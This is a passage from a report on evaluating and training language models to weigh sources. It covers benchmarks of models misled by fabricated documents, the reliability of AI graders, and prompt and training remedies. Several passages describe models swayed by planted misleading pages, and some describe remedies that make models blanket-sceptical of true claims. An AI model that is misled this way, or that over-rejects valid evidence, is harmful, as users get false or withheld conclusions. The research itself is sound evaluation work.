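| *DRNOISE* | Checking a false statement against records | No honest documents by interested authors |
| Zhu and colleagues' test | Endorsing a false conclusion in a report | As above |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues' test | Changing an answer in response to a news site | Claims are single figures |
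| MontageLie | Noticing true events in a false order | No sources or motives |
| MisBelief | Believing fabricated evidence | No true claims |
| Wu and colleagues' sponsored videos | Taking an adviser's motives into account | No check on whether the ratings are right |

These tests also lack pairs that favour or criticise the model's own developer or a political side.

Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* does use whole documents, though they are news articles rather than sales pages. Models read 43 articles and identified the people and organisations quoted. They got names, titles and types of source right 80% to 93% of the time, but the best model scored only 56% on identifying why the article included each source. A reader of Fernhill's page similarly has to ask why it cites the pollution studies.

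### What can make the results misleading

A model may recognise a true claim from its training data instead of judging the evidence, and the test itself may have been in that data. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, warns that filters that look for matching text can miss paraphrased test questions. It also reports that some models scored sharply lower on problems released after their training data ended.

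Invented facts avoid this problem but may reveal that the document is a test. Ahdritz and Kleiman mention that models occasionally suspected the information was fictional, and a model that suspects this may read the document differently from a real page. The tester can add some real documents published after the model's training and see whether the results agree, although scores from a small set are noisy.

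If experts disagree about a claim, the answer key may reflect only the tester's opinion. Guan's village study avoided this problem for claims about spirits by measuring how much belief in the same claim depended on which forecaster endorsed it. The same method would suit the political pairs, because the tester can see that a model treats the parties differently without knowing which one is right.

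Many tests use an AI model to grade written answers, and the grader may share the faults of the model under test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a human check of VeriScore, a program that labels claims as supported or unsupported. People confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The sample was balanced between the two labels, so these figures don't give its overall accuracy. A grader that often wrongly labels claims "unsupported" would make an over-sceptical model look better than it is. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B marked claims false because of minor rounding until the researchers changed its instructions.

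The tester should have people check a sample of each kind of verdict. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to write the misleading documents, run some of the agents and grade the reports, which could have biased the results. However, the model's grades matched human annotators' grades on 99.7% of 300 reports.

Graders also need a rule for vague warnings. In the rubric from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), recommending a product counts as an endorsement even if the agent adds "consult your doctor". By the same rule, "Fernhill's filter cuts absences by 30%, though results may vary" is an endorsement.

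A model that does well on a quiz may still fail in a longer task. GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 DRNoise questions correctly when it received all the records at once along with the false document, but only 12 in a comparable run where it had to search for them. Finding information is only part of the difficulty. In *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), which tested nine models on research tasks, failed searches caused 12% to 14% of errors, while mistakes in working out the answer and in judging confidence caused over 70%.

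*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap in tests that involved no searching. In one example, an analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports that 75% stayed, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. The real margin for a sample of that size is about 1.7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 identified this flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone. But when the analyst was one of four people disagreeing in a workplace chat, impossible statistics influenced the model's estimate almost as much as valid ones.

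A test should therefore also include a realistic task. For example, the tester could ask an agent to choose a classroom filter, let it find Fernhill's page by searching, and examine what it recommends and why.

### Judging a remedy

A remedy, such as a warning in the prompt, has to lower belief in false claims without lowering belief in true ones. The overall score can improve even if the remedy fails to do this. Suppose a warning makes the invented Model X subtract 30 points from every probability, stopping at 0%. Its belief in the false claim about the month falls from 70% to 40%, but its belief in the two true claims also falls, from 90% to 60%. Its Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.12, although the model is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

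Pradhan and Goley tested remedies on both valid and impossible statistics. They measured how far one dissenting source pulled a model's estimate away from the other sources, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model adopted the dissenting source's figure). The table shows the effect of a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
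|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The researchers conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism instead of better judgement, which seems too harsh on the checklist. It somewhat reduced the influence of valid statistics in the first three models, but the gap in influence between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six, growing from 0.01 to 0.22 in Claude Opus 4.5. However, the checklist is unrealistic because a user would have to know the flaw in advance. A more practical instruction to check that each source's numbers were consistent reduced the influence of valid statistics in every model, and clearly widened the gap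 only in Claude Opus 4.5.

Prompts also helped in DRNoise. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two prompts that told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised them to 64 and 67, but these prompts described the trap. The test also included no honest summaries, so it did not measure whether the agent would wrongly reject them.

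Combining remedies doesn't always help. Zhu and colleagues tested two remedies, telling agents to verify what they found and having a second agent check the finished report. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, each remedy alone reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion from 76% to 57% or 58%, but the two together reduced it only to 62%. The second agent searched the same collection of documents as the first, so it could find the misleading ones again.

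A harness can fail in the same way as a prompt. Robinson and colleagues' harness protected agents from bad advice but lost most of the benefit of good advice. A tester should decide in advance how much a remedy may reduce belief in true claims, and then test the remedy on documents and tricks that its designers haven't seen.

### Training models to weigh sources

Some researchers have tried to train better judgement into the model itself. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied fact-checkers that see a label such as "high trust" or "low trust" next to each piece of evidence. They argue that the evidence's content should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect only how confident the model is and whether it asks for more evidence.

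In one test, researchers swapped the high and low reliability labels on sources and left the evidence unchanged. Confidence and requests for evidence each moved in the right direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap changed 4% to 23% of Qwen3 models' confident verdicts. Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which is often defensible, since a reader who can't check a text has good reason to doubt it when its source is unreliable. Switches between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to justify.

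Training that rewarded only correct verdicts made the problem worse in Qwen3-8B, the larger of two models. In the main test, the share of changed verdicts rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. One likely reason is that every training claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could learn to call a claim false whenever its source was labeled low-trust.

Su and colleagues then trained the models on each claim twice, with the original and the swapped labels but the same correct verdict. This reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six tests of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, without making it less accurate. The training had no detectable effect on Qwen3-8B, so it may not work on the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

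Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise when several pages rely on one original source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, they examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao assistant that had already passed a correctness check. A third of the answers cited several pages that all traced back to the same source.

The researchers trained a small model to grade answers from 1 to 7. The model checks in turn whether an answer cites relevant evidence, uses more than one source, uses independent sources, identifies conflicts between them and handles those conflicts well. The grade depends on the first check that the answer fails. An answer that cited ten copies of Fernhill's press release as confirmation would get a 3. When the researchers used these grades as the only reward for training Qwen3-8B, its average grade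 from a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. The grades measure how well an answer uses its sources, so the increase doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

Training can also target confidence. One method, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewards both correctness and calibration:

reward = c − (q − c)²

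Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer with 10% confidence scores −0.01, so the score rewards the model for admitting doubt. But better calibration doesn't guarantee better answers. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a training run on competition mathematics in which the Brier score generally kept improving while accuracy peaked early and then fell. Anyone who trains a model this way to judge persuasive documents should also separately track its accuracy on true, false and unsupported claims.
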